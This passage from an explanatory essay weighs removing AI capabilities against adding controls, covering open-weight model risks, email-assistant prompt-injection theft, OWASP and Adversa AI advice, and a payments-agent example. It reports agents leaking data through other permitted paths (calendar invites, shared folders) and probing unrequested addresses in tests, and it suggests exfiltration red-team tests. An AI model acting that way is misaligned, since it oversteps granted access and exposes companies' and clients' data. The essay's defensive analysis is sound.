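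Removal matters more for models like Kimi because Moonshot publishes their weights, the files needed to run a model on one's own computers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor conversations, ban accounts or add new controls on someone else's machine. NIST reports that the safeguards in an earlier model, Kimi K3, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by the US and British governments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

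Someone who has the weights can also try to train the missing ability back in. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in 2025 on models whose training data left out material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, much better than earlier methods. However, they could still use the information if it was in their input, so a search tool could restore part of what the filtering had removed. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

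None of this would help much with the email assistant, because an office model needs to be able to find and send documents. To prevent the theft, the company has to change the assistant's access.

### Adversa AI and OWASP on cutting capability

Adversa AI and OWASP seem to give opposite advice about removing capabilities. For agents with a large attack surface and weak defences, Adversa AI says the only way to improve is to add controls, because shrinking the attack surface would mean "stripping the capability that makes the agent valuable". OWASP considers a flaw that scores only 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS because of the agent's features. For such flaws, it advises companies to reduce the agent's autonomy, restrict its tools and shorten its memory.

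OWASP and Adversa AI disagree less than they appear to. OWASP compares these limits with repairing the flaw, not with adding controls, and its list of remedies also includes more human oversight, which is a control. Adversa AI is right about a coding agent that has to run commands to do its job. But many agents have permissions that nobody uses, such as an email assistant with cloud credentials. Removing those permissions sacrifices no benefit, so it is better than any control that costs money.

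For new deployments, Adversa AI instead advises starting with a narrow agent, proving that its controls work and then expanding it deliberately. It points out that an agent's scope is easy to expand but hard to contract later. The break-even rule helps explain why. Before launch, nobody depends on the email assistant's ability to send messages. A year later, the sales team may have built its routine around that ability, and the cost of removing it could have grown from almost nothing to $300,000.

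### How a removal can fail

Employees may replace a removed capability with something riskier. Suppose the company stops its approved AI assistant from sending email to outsiders, and annoyed staff connect private assistants to a tenth of the company's incoming email. If those assistants receive 100 hostile emails a year and 20% succeed, the company loses $1 million a year at $50,000 per successful attack. It would have been better off letting the approved assistant keep sending, even if the private ones restored all the lost convenience. Blocking unapproved tools from the mail server would help. Letting the approved assistant send only to an allow-list of existing clients would also help, because it gives employees most of what they wanted.

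An agent may also be able to do the same thing with its remaining tools. OpenAI warns that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path. An assistant that can't send email might still put a client list into a calendar invitation or a folder that a supplier can open. This can happen without an attacker, because agents sometimes respond to an error by looking for a workaround. In tests by Du and colleagues, unprotected agents behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs when a web page they needed didn't exist, for example by probing addresses nobody had asked them to visit. Tool Filter reduced the rate only to 75%, while RATION prevented the behavior in every run.

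The company can look for such routes by telling the assistant to get a harmless file to an outside address by any means available. It should repeat the test when it installs a stronger model, which might find a route that the old one missed.

Removing an ability also takes it away from people who use it for defence. Security teams need to find flaws in their own software, and Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations do so. A developer that runs its own model can keep the ability and limit access to approved teams, as OpenAI does, but a developer that publishes the weights can't. If attackers can already download an equally capable hacking model, filtering the new one hurts defenders and barely slows attackers. Moonshot seems to have had this in mind, because it says it wants to avoid publishing weights that extend the absolute limit of cyber capability.

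### Conditions that favour each choice

| Condition | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the permission | Remove it |
| One successful attack could ruin the company | Remove the permission, or cap the damage |
| Attackers are strong, or nobody has tested the control against ones who adapt | Remove the permission |
| A small part of the permission provides most of the benefit | Keep that part and remove the rest |
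| The system can't do its job without the permission | Add controls |
| Losses are small and the company can reverse them | Add a cheap control, or do nothing |
| Employees would switch to an unapproved tool | Keep a narrower version and add controls |

A company can limit the same system in several ways. A payments agent, for example, has to pay people to do its job, and one bad payment could bankrupt the company. The company could let it pay only suppliers already on file, and have the bank refuse payments beyond a total of $20,000 a day. An attacker who took over the agent could then cost the company at most $20,000 a day, however capable the model was. The company would still need a control that detects bad payments on the first day, because losses at that rate would reach $600,000 in a month.
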